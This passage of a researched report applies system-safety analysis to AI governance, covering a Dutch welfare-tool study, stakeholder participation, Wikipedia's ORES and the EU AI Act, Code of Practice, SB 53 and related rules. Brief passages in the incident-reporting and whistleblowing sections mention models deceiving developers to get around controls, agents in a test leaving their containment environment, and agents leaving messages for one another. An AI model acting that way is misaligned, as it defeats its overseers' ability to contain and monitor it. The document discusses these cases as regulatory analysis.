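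None of the study's eight participants took part as a benefit claimant. Four worked for the city, three on algorithm governance and one as the manager responsible for Avola. Two worked for the municipal ombudsman, who mediates between residents and the city. The other two came from civil society organisations, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Open State Foundation.

The researchers interviewed the city's staff and drew a first map of the system, mostly from the register. They held a workshop where the four outsiders discussed what they expected of the register. Two three-hour mapping workshops followed, one for the city's staff and one for the outsiders. After a 20-minute introduction to STPA, the participants received the map on a large sheet of paper and a worksheet with 11 questions, such as where they would place themselves and what was missing. They worked alone for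 40 minutes and then compared notes for another 40. Six of the eight took part in this stage, and the researchers combined their six maps into one.

The city's staff added the politicians who commission Avola and decide whether to approve it, and the bodies those politicians answer to. The civil society staff added complaint channels missing from the register, including the data protection authority and the civil courts. They also asked whether the city's risk assessments still applied to the version of Avola in use. The ombudsman's staff added the least, mainly counsellors and youth organisations that residents might turn to for help.

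They had doubts about the exercise itself. One said that their work was about "the human interest", in contrast to the map's systems view. The other pointed out that the meeting between resident and caseworker was the only human connection on the map. Both cared more about how a decision affects a resident than about how the system works. De Troya and colleagues accept that such maps cannot convey the human story and are unlikely to address the concerns of affected residents.

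### How a wrongful refusal could survive

The researchers then carried out the rest of the STPA themselves. They wrote four hypothetical loss scenarios, which together follow a wrongful refusal from the caseworker to the courts.

In the opening scenario, Avola relies on out-of-date records about a resident and wrongly recommends refusing benefits. The caseworker could catch the error, but trusts the tool because it seems only to apply the law. Time pressure, or having to justify every departure from Avola's advice, could make the caseworker more likely to follow it.

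The resident then complains to the city, which passes the complaint to the caseworker. The city's own impact assessment showed that the city did not track Avola's errors, so staff might settle complaints one at a time without comparing them. Nobody would then notice that several complaints came from the same fault, or ask the contractor to correct it.

Suppose a faulty rule wrongly denies benefits to 100 residents a year who have recently moved house, and ten of them complain. Ten caseworkers each correct one file and consider the matter closed. The other 90 residents still have no benefits, and the rule will refuse another 100 people next year. Anyone who read the ten complaints together would probably notice that all ten people had moved.

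In the third scenario, the resident goes to the ombudsman. The ombudsman asks how the contractor turned the law into software, and the city hands over its impact assessment. The assessment mentions "legal tests" but does not explain them, so the ombudsman cannot give the resident a proper answer.

In the last scenario, which ends in court, a civil society organisation wants to sue but needs evidence of wrongdoing. The public register confirms only that the city carried out its assessments. Even the full assessment gives no figures on errors, and describes them as "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. The researchers found no evidence in it that Avola had violated anyone's fundamental rights, but an outsider who suspected a violation would have had little information with which to investigate.

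### What so small a study can show

De Troya and colleagues conclude that the participants helped them identify hazards that the register alone would not have revealed. Their account supports this, but a public register is easy to improve on. Experts with access to the city's internal documents might have found the same hazards without the participants. Some of the most revealing details, including the lack of error figures, came from the impact assessment, which the city let the researchers read. A stronger test would be to give two teams the same documents, have only one team work with outsiders, and compare the hazards they find.

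The study shows that people with no training in STPA can correct and extend a map of a control structure in an afternoon. The groups noticed different gaps, which suggests that it matters whom the analysts invite. Because the study involved eight people from one city, it cannot show how often complaints go uncompared elsewhere, or whether acting on the analysis would prevent wrongful refusals.

Participants worked only on the map, so the study did not test whether affected people would choose different losses. The losses in the published extract are denial of benefits, deteriorating system performance, and inability to contest a decision. The childcare benefits scandal suggests that a claimant might have added debt or eviction.

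### Participation in the AI industry

Official guidance already asks AI developers to involve outsiders. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) reviewed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations outside the private sector, including the United Nations and Amnesty International. Twenty-six of these organisations hoped participation would shift some power over decisions to affected people, 22 expected it to help developers anticipate risks, and 15 wanted it to support public scrutiny and monitoring.

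To compare this with practice, Kallina and colleagues surveyed 130 people who build AI commercially and interviewed ten of them. Most survey questions were about one system the respondent had worked on.

| Group | Said the system affected this group | Involved this group |
|---|---|---|
| Affected people who do not use the system | 32% | 11% |
| The general public | 28% | 4% |

At least one respondent in five had therefore worked on a system that affected non-users without involving any of them. Kallina and colleagues also found that developers were not significantly more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it. Developers mostly consulted the people who would use the product, and 58% had involved them. Their most common reasons were commercial, such as understanding customers' needs. Only 11% said they wanted to give affected people some control.

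Involvement also tended to come late. The most common methods were prototype trials and usability tests, which usually take place after developers have settled a product's purpose. None of the ten interviewees had set a system's objectives together with its users or other affected people. Eight said that what they learned from outsiders could conflict with their company's commercial interests. One had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, but management cared only about the risk of bad press.

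Most respondents came through a paid survey platform, and most were men based in Britain. The invitation mentioned stakeholder involvement, so it probably attracted people who already cared about the subject. If so, practice in the wider industry may be worse. Interviews with ten people can explain the survey results but provide little evidence of how common each experience is.

Only 28% of the survey's respondents said they involved outsiders to meet legal requirements, but those who did ranked it as their second most important reason. Kallina and colleagues infer that legal pressure could make companies involve people who bring in no revenue, and they want that pressure to apply from the moment a company chooses a system's purpose.

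### When participation changed a system

Wikipedia offers a more encouraging example. Volunteers write and monitor the encyclopedia, and its English edition alone receives about 142,000 edits a day, which appear immediately, without review. Halfaker and Geiger (2020) describe ORES, a service that scores edits by how likely they are to be damaging, so that volunteers know which to check first. At the time, it ran 110 models in 44 languages. The volunteers affected by its mistakes could help train the models, report errors and decide how to use the scores.

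On Italian Wikipedia, a volunteer set up a page where others could list good edits that the model had wrongly flagged. Within hours, volunteers had sorted the mistakes into groups, including one for corrections to the verb "to have". The engineers had taught the models for every language to treat "ha" as a sign of vandalism, because English-speaking vandals often type laughter into articles, but in Italian "ha" means "has". The engineers removed it from the Italian list, and the model improved. Halfaker and Geiger write that they might never have found the fault themselves.

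Soon after launch, people also reported that ORES was biased against editors who had not registered. The engineers rescored a set of edits as though unregistered or new editors had made them all. The type of model they were using flagged nearly every edit as damaging, but another type could still tell good edits from bad, which allowed them to reduce the bias. On Basque Wikipedia, a volunteer noticed that the model for judging articles gave too much weight to links that sort articles by subject. Removing those links from the model slightly lowered its measured accuracy, but editors said its judgements now matched their own better.

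In each of these cases the engineers made the change, but on Spanish Wikipedia the volunteers acted on their own. A program called PatruBOT automatically undid any edit with a high enough ORES score, and its developer had set the threshold far too low. Angry editors collected its mistakes, discussed them and agreed that it should stop. A volunteer administrator then blocked its account, without needing help from the engineers or the foundation that runs Wikipedia's servers. A replacement with a higher threshold took over in 2018.

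The evidence comes from people close to the project. Halfaker led ORES, and Geiger helped conceive it and later co-wrote *Unsafe at any AUC*. Kroll and colleagues present ORES as a success but stress that participation worked because everything around the model supported it. Wikipedia's volunteers could already discuss problems in public, reach a collective decision and block a harmful program. A benefit claimant usually has none of these powers and has much more to lose than a Wikipedia editor.

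### Consultation without power

Critics often call participation a performance. Kroll and colleagues describe a debate among designers about "pseudo-participation", where designers feel empathetic and participants feel heard but nothing changes. They cite work arguing that meaningful involvement requires redistributing power. Both companies and academic projects have this weakness. Kallina and colleagues cite a review of 80 research articles on software developed with outsiders, which found that in most of them the outsiders had no influence over the software's core objectives.

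In system safety terms, people whom a developer consults but may ignore can help the developer observe but have no power to act, so an analyst should not count them as a safeguard. The remedy is to put them on the diagram with a control action of their own, such as the right to suspend a tool until somebody has answered a certain number of similar complaints. A simple check on any consultation is to ask which loss, constraint or requirement changed because of it.

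This does not settle how much power affected people should have. Claimants may want a hearing before the office stops any payment, while taxpayers may want it to stop payments at the first sign of fraud. Elected officials usually have to decide between such demands. Affected people can still have a guaranteed say in which losses an analysis covers, even if someone else decides how to weigh those losses.

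### The burden of taking part

Participation takes time, often from people who have little to spare. Some of the ORES models needed volunteers to label tens of thousands of examples. At 15 seconds each, 20,000 labels would take about 83 hours. Wikipedia's editors choose to do this work, but a parent fighting a repayment demand has not volunteered to help check a system's safety.

Designers can reduce the burden by paying people and by asking only for information they can't get another way. Claimants don't need to explain the software, and one well-run meeting about losses may be more useful than months of general consultation. The burden is smallest when people's ordinary actions provide the information. Somebody who contests a refusal has already described the problem, so the office can look for patterns across appeals without asking claimants for anything more.

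### Experts and intermediaries

De Troya and colleagues acknowledge that experts still largely lead safety analysis, and that STPA imposes a particular view of the world. Dobbe similarly warns that system safety methods always change or reinforce power relations. An STPA diagram may reduce a resident's account of being disbelieved to an arrow labelled "complaint". The ombudsman's staff seem to have had a similar concern.

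One reply is that affected people could help choose which losses the analysis should cover before anyone draws a diagram, since that choice requires no technical vocabulary. Experts could then do the detailed analysis and bring back the loss scenarios, short stories that a claimant can correct. A claimant might say, "I would never have phoned, because I was afraid of losing the rest of my benefits," and that correction could change a safety constraint. The Dutch study did not try this division of work, so the proposal has no evidence behind it.

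Another reply is to involve people who speak for those affected. De Troya and colleagues point out that people may know they have suffered an injustice but need legal or technical help to prove it. In the Netherlands, a city council appoints the municipal ombudsman, and the city must cooperate with the ombudsman's investigations. Civil society organisations lack that authority, but they can publicise a problem and put pressure on those who have it.

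Representatives also have their own interests and blind spots. In the mapping workshop, the civil society staff concentrated on technical details, governance and complaints procedures. An ombudsman mostly hears from people who complain, who may differ from those who give up. Even an open community such as Wikipedia can neglect some of its members. Volunteers who could write software and wanted to remove vandalism fast built most of Wikipedia's early tools. Halfaker and Geiger report that the resulting system of warnings and rejections treated newcomers impersonally and caused a steady decline in the number of editors.

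Intermediaries are therefore best suited to work that needs expertise or access, such as reading an impact assessment or bringing a case. They are a weaker substitute for claimants in deciding what counts as a loss. Whoever runs the process should at least record whom each participant represents, how they could know that group's views, and which groups had no representative.

### Who is affected by a general-purpose model?

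While a city's welfare tool affects the people who apply for welfare there, a model behind a chatbot may affect people in almost every country, through products its developer has never seen. Kallina and colleagues admit that developers can rarely involve everyone their system affects, and they leave open how participation should work for models whose uses are unclear.

Each use of such a model still affects an identifiable group of people, which is part of the answer. If the city built its welfare tool on a general-purpose model, the people affected would still be its claimants. The city could involve them, and its contract could require the model's developer to respond to what they report. ORES divided the work in a similar way. A central team ran the models, but each language community could decide how to use the scores and where to set the threshold. Dutch volunteers at first opposed a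 model for rating article quality. They agreed to a trial once they learned that it would use their own standards and that each editor could choose whether to see its scores.

The developer could also define some groups by how harm reaches them, such as people whose photographs others turn into sexual images, or speakers of languages in which a model's safeguards work poorly. These groups cross national borders, but they are specific enough for the developer to find organisations that know them well.

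Neither approach works for a disaster that could harm anyone, such as an attack with a biological weapon. No sample of participants could claim to speak for everyone at risk, and nobody could contest the outcome afterwards. Affected people could contribute most before release, when somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Governments have a better claim than companies to make that decision for the public.

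## What regulators have adopted

Governments can adopt a safety recommendation to different degrees. At a minimum, they can include it in voluntary guidance. A legislature can go further and require it by law, and an authority can then enforce the law through inspections, orders and fines. Adoption is most complete when there is also evidence that the rule has reduced harm. Kroll and colleagues stress the need for such evidence when they call much auditing and documentation of AI models "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", carried out without considering how these practices lead to safer outcomes.

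By December 2026, each of the six recommendations had some counterpart in law or official guidance. The fourth, on operators and organisations, had counterparts in rules on human oversight and in rules on safety culture and whistleblowing. System safety may not have influenced these counterparts, because two older bodies of law produce similar rules. Product-safety law makes manufacturers control the risks of goods such as lifts and medical devices before selling them. Fundamental-rights law protects people against discrimination, intrusion and arbitrary decisions. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, draws on both.

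The Act's central duty on risk closely follows EU product law. The European Commission's text of *Article 9* requires that the "residual risk associated with each hazard" be acceptable. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices uses almost the same phrase, which also resembles Leveson's language. Both laws require manufacturers to design risks out first, then add protective measures, then inform and train users, an order similar to the one system safety engineers recommend. The Act's main addition is that providers must consider risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems* (Riehle, 2026) describes how the EU's rights agency has examined the Act as a means of protecting rights in areas such as policing and social benefits.

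Direct influence from system safety is harder to find. According to Dobbe's biography, his research informed the AI Act's environmental assessments and the Dutch algorithm watchdog, neither of which is a form of hazard analysis. The International AI Safety Report mentions STPA, but the report is non-binding advice to governments.

### The AI Act's timetable

The Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as deciding who receives welfare benefits or sorting emergency patients, or because it is a safety component of a product that an outside body must assess before sale.

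Neither set of duties applies yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both. According to the law firm Cooley, it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first set would have started. The duties for listed uses now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for products on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

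The main reasons the Omnibus gives for the delay are that the technical standards companies would follow and the national arrangements for supervising and assessing systems were not ready. Dobbe had criticised the same standards in February 2025, arguing that product-safety standards concentrate on technical measures and would never be sufficient on their own. He also cited a campaign group's finding that the technology industry dominated the bodies writing the standards.

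Systems already in use on the new dates are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A city that installs a welfare tool in November 2027 could therefore use it for almost three years before the duties apply.

### Whole-system scope

A recital of the AI Act, as worded in *AI Act Documents*, includes risks from "the interaction between the AI system and the environment within which it operates". Recitals explain the law but do not bind anyone. The binding text in Article 9 is narrower and covers only risks that the provider (the company that develops the system or has it developed) can reasonably reduce through design or technical information.

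For crime-prediction software, this covers the arrest records used as training data but not how officers treat people on the street, which Dobbe also leaves to institutions. The Act gives some of that work to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. This is a sensible division of responsibility, but dangers that arise between the provider and the deployer can still go unexamined.

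Two definitions narrow the scope further. The first, of a safety component, applies to products. After the Omnibus, a component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its "failure or malfunctioning" would endanger people or property. The failure test comes from reliability engineering. A part that endangers people while working as designed, such as a convenience feature that makes drivers less attentive, may meet neither test, although Leveson's first lesson is that such parts can cause accidents. Uses on the Act's other list, including welfare eligibility, do not depend on this definition.

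The second definition, of AI itself, limits the Act to systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs. Avola, the Dutch welfare tool that de Troya and colleagues studied, applies written rules and does not learn, so it may fall outside the Act even though its city lists it as high risk. A wrongful refusal would harm a resident in the same way whichever kind of software recommended it, and hazard analysis starts from that refusal rather than from the technology.

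In the European Union, if a company turns another firm's product into a high-risk system, the original provider must now tell that company about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it technical access for testing. A provider that breaks this duty can be fined. This helps with the problem Dobbe raised about companies building on software they did not make. But the original provider can avoid the duty by clearly stating that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

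American guidance is closer to Dobbe's language. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework describes AI systems as "inherently socio-technical", shaped by social dynamics and human behaviour. It also advises developers to learn from safety practice in transport and healthcare. It is the clearest statement of this recommendation, but it is voluntary, which makes it one of the weakest forms of uptake.

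### Dobbe and the Code of Practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and the strictest apply to those that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Providers of these models must assess and reduce such risks. They can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted with advice from industry, researchers and civil society. The final version appeared in July 2025, and its safety and security chapter applies only to models that pose systemic risk.

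Dobbe wrote his critique during the drafting. He made two complaints that can be used to assess the final text, though he didn't propose amendments. He objected that the drafters had split technical and non-technical measures between working groups, and that the draft repeated the split. He wanted measures designed for the whole system, including how its technical and social parts interact. He also argued that safety depends on context, so a code should add what product standards leave out.

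The final Code partly addresses the first complaint. A single chapter now covers the whole process of identifying risks, deciding whether they are acceptable, adding safeguards and reporting incidents. It also requires the company to say who is responsible for managing each risk, who supports and monitors that work, and who checks it independently. This resembles the separation of powers in SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, although banks and other large companies have long used a similar arrangement. Putting these duties in one chapter doesn't ensure that anyone analyses how they interact. A company could still have one team test the model while another writes the policy on responsibilities.

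The second complaint still largely applies. The Code acknowledges that context matters, but the factors it tells companies to consider are all technical: the system architecture, the other software around a model and the computing power available when it runs. They leave out the people who use and oversee the model, which was also Dobbe's objection to the International AI Safety Report's definition of "system". The Code's drafters had limited room to go further, because the Act's rules on general-purpose models apply to those who make the models. Other parts of the law cover the organizations that use them, such as hospitals and welfare offices.

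The Act's duties on these models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. A company that declines to sign the Code must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

### Identifying hazards

Article 9 requires providers to identify the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks", estimate the risks from foreseeable misuse, and revise the analysis using data from actual use. Providers must continue this process throughout the system's life. As written, these requirements are a strong version of the second recommendation, and they will be binding for many uses from December 2027.

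The article does not prescribe a method, so a provider could use STPA, hold a series of meetings, or list component failures with FMEA. FMEA may miss hazards that involve no failure.

In the invented hospital, the duty to analyse risks would fall on the triage tool's supplier, because emergency triage is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. A careful supplier might foresee that a patient could get worse after the tool had correctly sent him to the routine queue. The supplier could not redesign the hospital's staffing, so it would probably write an instruction telling nurses to check the queue every hour. Whether a nurse was available to do so would depend on the hospital.

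The Code of Practice is more specific about the most capable models. Companies must always consider four risks, and look for others: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each risk, they develop scenarios and then model how harm could occur, using methods that are at least "state-of-the-art". These scenarios are the closest official counterpart to STPA's loss scenarios. STPA could plausibly meet the requirement, but so could other methods.

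The NIST framework uses an international standard's definition of safety, under which an AI system should not lead to "a state in which human life, health, property, or the environment is endangered". This is close to system safety's definition of a hazard as a state of the system. The framework's first practical task, "map", is to establish the setting in which people will use the system. The framework gives organisations a good place to start but does not include a method for tracing a dangerous state to the decisions that cause it.

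### Constraints and thresholds

A ban is the simplest safety constraint a legislature can write. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned some practices, including using only profiling or personality traits to predict that somebody will commit a crime. A ban can work without an estimate of probability, but its wording determines how much it covers. Software that predicts which districts will have more crime, as in the policing example, may be lawful because it does not make predictions about individuals.

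The newest bans took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the rule if its system is intended to produce such material, or if such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

This second part closely resembles a safety constraint. It identifies a dangerous state, makes a particular company responsible, and requires that company to prevent the output and correct reported misuse. The recitals list possible safeguards, such as cleaning training data, training models to refuse, filtering outputs and restricting use. Under the recitals, what is reasonable depends partly on how the provider distributes the system, including whether it is open source. The drafters justify the rule by the dignity,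 privacy and safety of women and children, so it comes from fundamental-rights and criminal law.

This constraint still depends on probability. According to the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the banned output. Somebody will have to decide how much reduction is sufficient, and a regulator would need to know both how often the system produces illegal images and how many attempts users make. For example, a system that produces one illegal image per million attempts will produce about ten a month if users make ten million attempts a month.

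Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that are set in advance and suit the system's intended purpose. Setting the threshold first makes it harder to lower the standard after a disappointing result. But the provider chooses the threshold, and testing the software's accuracy does little to assess how people work with it. A triage tool could meet a 95% accuracy target in a hospital where staff no longer recheck the cases it marks as routine.

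California's SB 53 also lets developers set their own thresholds. The law has been in force since January 2026 and covers companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they approach "defining and assessing thresholds" for dangerous capabilities. The law defines a catastrophic risk partly by its scale, which must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It does not set an acceptable probability for such an event.

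New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is largely modelled on the California law. Both laws require companies to disclose and follow their own policies, and penalise false statements. The public can then hold developers to what they publish, but a reckless company could still comply by following its published policy. The Code of Practice goes further by requiring companies to define measurable levels of risk, leave a safety margin, and proceed only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. The company still makes the first judgement, though the Commission can challenge it.

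### Human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's text, lists what a human overseer must be able to do. This list closely matches the four conditions of control.

| Condition | What Article 14 requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | Whether the employer rewards speed instead |
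| Power to act | Overseers can override an output, or stop the system "in a safe state" | Whether they must justify each override |
| Observation | They can monitor the system and detect anomalies | Whether they see evidence other than its output |
| Model | They understand its capacities and limits, and remain aware of automation bias | Whether awareness changes what they do |

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laws rarely name a psychological weakness, and this provision comes closer than most to the fourth recommendation, but it still relies on the overseer to remember the bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) object that the Act concentrates on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. They also question whether requiring awareness is enough.

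The caseworker with 2.4 minutes per claim could have software that meets every requirement in the table. She could have completed her training, understand the tool's limits and have a button to overrule it, and still lack the time to read the file. Another article of the Act requires deployers to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A regulator could reasonably interpret "support" to include time, but the Act sets no workload limit. AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisor, has published a guideline on human oversight, and such guidelines could give overseers specific limits.

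The strictest rule in Article 14 applies to systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This is the kind of redundancy Leveson recommends, provided the second person does not just copy the first. However, national or EU law can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could have especially serious consequences.

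The Omnibus weakened a related duty. Since February 2025, organisations had been required to ensure, as far as they could, that staff working with AI had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". They now need only take measures to support its development, and do not have to "guarantee any specific level" for anyone. The drafters said the original duty burdened smaller companies and did not suit every organisation. Leveson's approach would put more weight on the design of the work than on training, so the change may matter less than it seems, but even in a well-designed job, an overseer who does not understand a tool cannot make up for its weaknesses.

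In the United States, the main federal rules come from memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers federal agencies' own use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the staff who operate them and provide suitable human oversight. They must also have an appropriate fail-safe to limit serious harm. The memorandum gave agencies a year to comply or stop using any system that did not meet the requirements, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements in writing. It binds the companies that sell to agencies only through their contracts.

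### Incident reporting

The fifth recommendation has produced the most specific rules. Four instruments set deadlines for reporting incidents.

| Instrument | Deadline after the company learns of the incident |
|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days, or 10 for a death, or 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU Code of Practice, most capable models | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
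| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours |

In the European Commission's text of the AI Act, *Article 73* sets the reporting rule for high-risk systems. It allows a provider to send an incomplete first report, so that a short deadline does not force it to guess at causes. The provider must then investigate. To protect evidence, as crash investigators do with wreckage, it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes.

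The Act counts a violation of laws protecting fundamental rights as a serious incident, along with deaths and damage to property. When a provider reports such a violation, the authority must inform the public bodies that protect those rights. This provision comes from rights law rather than engineering. It could bring a case like the childcare benefits scandal, which a system modelled on aviation's would not cover, into incident reporting, but the provider would first have to recognise that a pattern of refusals is discriminatory. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, in some sectors that already have their own reporting rules, the Act requires providers to report only these rights violations.

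The Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, but it did not postpone the reporting duty in Article 73. That duty has formally applied since August 2026, even though the rules that determine which systems it covers do not yet apply. In practice, companies will probably have little to report under it until December 2027. The Act required guidance on reporting by 2 August 2025, but the European Commission (2025, *AI Act*) published only a draft, on 26 September that year, and asked for comments.

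The Act also requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform throughout each system's lifetime. The Commission was originally due to set a binding template for the monitoring plan by February 2026, but the European Union replaced this with guidance, due by 2 September 2027. A template matters because suppliers of triage tools, for example, could otherwise all count missed patients differently, and nobody could then compare the tools.

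The largest gap is still the reporting of near misses. Article 73 applies only when an incident has led to serious harm or a legal violation. Under the Code of Practice, a company's report of a serious incident should include relevant patterns from its monitoring, which may include data on near misses, but a near miss alone does not trigger a report. The Code calls for a "root cause analysis" that describes the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed. An investigator following Leveson would also ask why managers had accepted those safeguards.

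California's definition is narrower in other ways. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. Deception counts without injury if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens during a test designed to elicit that behaviour. It is unclear whether the July attack on Hugging Face would qualify, because nobody was reported hurt and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception. The attack would more clearly qualify under a definition based on hazardous states, because the agents had left the environment meant to contain them.

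Europe has gone furthest in giving a regulator the power to investigate. The Omnibus put the Commission's AI Office in charge of supervising many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff, appoint outside experts, and order a company to preserve data or explain a system. A company that refuses faces penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay, or up to €5 million a day for a company with annual turnover of €36.5 billion. METR and Redwood, by contrast, could investigate OpenAI only on terms that OpenAI accepted.

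These are still enforcement powers. The AI Office investigates whether a company has broken the law, and it can close a case by accepting binding commitments. In Macrae's terms, it is closer to a blade runner than a tin kicker. Employees may be reluctant to talk openly to officials who can fine their employer, and an accident in which no rule was broken may never be investigated.

### Affected people

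Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. They must list the groups likely to be affected, the specific harms those groups could suffer, and what the deployer will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain. They must then send the results to the supervising authority.

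A good assessment of this kind would overlap with the first step of STPA, because it would identify who could be harmed and how. But the article doesn't require deployers to consult the people they list. A recital suggests involving those people's representatives where appropriate, but deployers are free to ignore it. Officials at the hypothetical welfare office could therefore list "late payment" as a minor harm without hearing from a claimant who had lost her home because of one.

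People have stronger rights once a system is in use. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe the Act has been broken can complain to the authority, and the AI Office can start using its powers after such a complaint. Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by a decision can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in it and the main elements of the decision. An explanation helps people find a mistake, but the article does not require anyone to re-examine the case. EU data-protection law gives people a right to contest some decisions, mainly those a machine makes without meaningful human involvement, but they have to contest others through ordinary appeals procedures.

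The bodies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain documents, a power that would have been useful to those investigating the childcare benefits scandal. Under the Omnibus, they now request documents from the supervising authority, which must obtain them from the company or public body if necessary. This may help smaller bodies that lack technical staff, but it adds a step and makes the bodies depend on how quickly the authority acts.

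The Omnibus also lets organisations process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, in more circumstances to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. This is the kind of data that made the scandal so serious. The law specifically mentions cases in which a system's "outputs influence inputs for future operations", which describes the feedback loop in predictive policing. The permission is useful because an office cannot easily tell whether its model discriminates without knowing which group people belong to. But it does not require most of the newly covered organisations to check for bias.

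NIST has an item recommending that organisations set up ways for users and "impacted communities" to "report problems and appeal system outcomes", and build this feedback into their evaluation of the system. The item covers both reporting and appeals and links them to evaluation, which neither Article 85 nor Article 86 does.

Federal agencies have a weaker version. The 2024 memorandum that preceded M-25-21 told them to consult affected communities about AI that could affect people's rights. M-25-21 refers instead to end users and the public. An end user may be the official who operates a tool, which leaves the claimant it misjudges covered only as a member of the public. M-25-21 still requires agencies to offer people remedies or appeals. In California, anyone can report critical safety incidents through the state's system, though ordinary people are unlikely to witness most of the events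 the law covers.

### Dutch registers and rights assessments

Dutch cities were publishing lists of their algorithms well before the AI Act's duties were due to apply. The national register's stated aims are to increase trust in government and to let citizens and organisations scrutinise it. The city that de Troya and colleagues studied listed 18 systems in use and two retired ones in its register, ranging from a low-risk tool for monitoring improper waste disposal to Avola.

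The entry for Avola described its data, its legal basis, the caseworker's role and how to complain. It left out who had taken part in the city's data-protection and fundamental-rights assessments and what those assessments had found. Freedom-of-information requests might reveal more, but civil society staff thought they would be too difficult for most residents.

Nobody has settled who should read these registers. Auditors in Rotterdam concluded that it was unclear whom their city's register was meant to inform. Some critics want registers to serve regulators and watchdogs instead of the general public. De Troya and colleagues also cite research suggesting that having to fill in a register can make officials take stock of their systems and check that safeguards exist. That would make a register useful even if few residents read it.

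The rights assessment has a similar purpose. Its designers intended it to help officials reflect, not to serve as a strict compliance test for outside auditors. That helps explain how the city could complete one without recording how often Avola was wrong. The researchers also drew a simpler explanation from interviews, that the city probably lacked the expertise or resources to do the assessment properly. A legal duty to carry out assessments would not give a city more expertise or resources.

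Both instruments grew out of efforts to make government open and to protect rights. Researchers applied system safety only later, when they used STPA to examine what the instruments left out. The case suggests that outsiders could learn from a register that a system exists, and that the system's owners could use a hazard analysis to decide which facts the register should contain, beginning with error rates and what happens to complaints.

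### Safety culture and whistleblowing

Regulators cannot order an organisation to have a good culture, but some have described one. NIST recommends policies that foster a "critical thinking and safety-first mindset". The Code of Practice asks companies to promote a healthy risk culture and lists signs of one, such as leaders who set clear expectations, staff who feel able to challenge decisions, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. A regulator could check some of these signs, for example by asking to see anonymous staff surveys or counting how often employees use an internal channel for raising concerns.

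Regulators have adopted firmer rules on whistleblowing. The EU's general whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. California's SB 53 protects employees who report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who raised a concern every month, and brief senior management at least every quarter. These requirements address one of the six failures that Kroll and colleagues describe, in which managers stop bad news from reaching their superiors.

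The California protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices agents leaving messages for one another might not qualify, although other employment laws may protect her.

These whistleblowing laws also don't create a just culture, in which people can report honest mistakes without fear of punishment. The laws grew out of employment and anti-corruption law, which explains why they are designed for cases where someone has something to hide. They protect employees who report their employer's wrongdoing, whereas NASA's aviation scheme also protects pilots who report their own mistakes. An AI company employee who accidentally gave an agent internet access for an hour would have little reason to invoke a whistleblowing law and might still fear dismissal.

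### From law to results

The clearest enforcement in the cases covered so far came under older rights laws rather than AI laws. A Dutch court struck down SyRI under the European Convention on Human Rights. In December 2021, the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax office €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory handling of data on childcare benefits. But the fine came eight years after the tax office adopted its risk model, when the harm had already happened.

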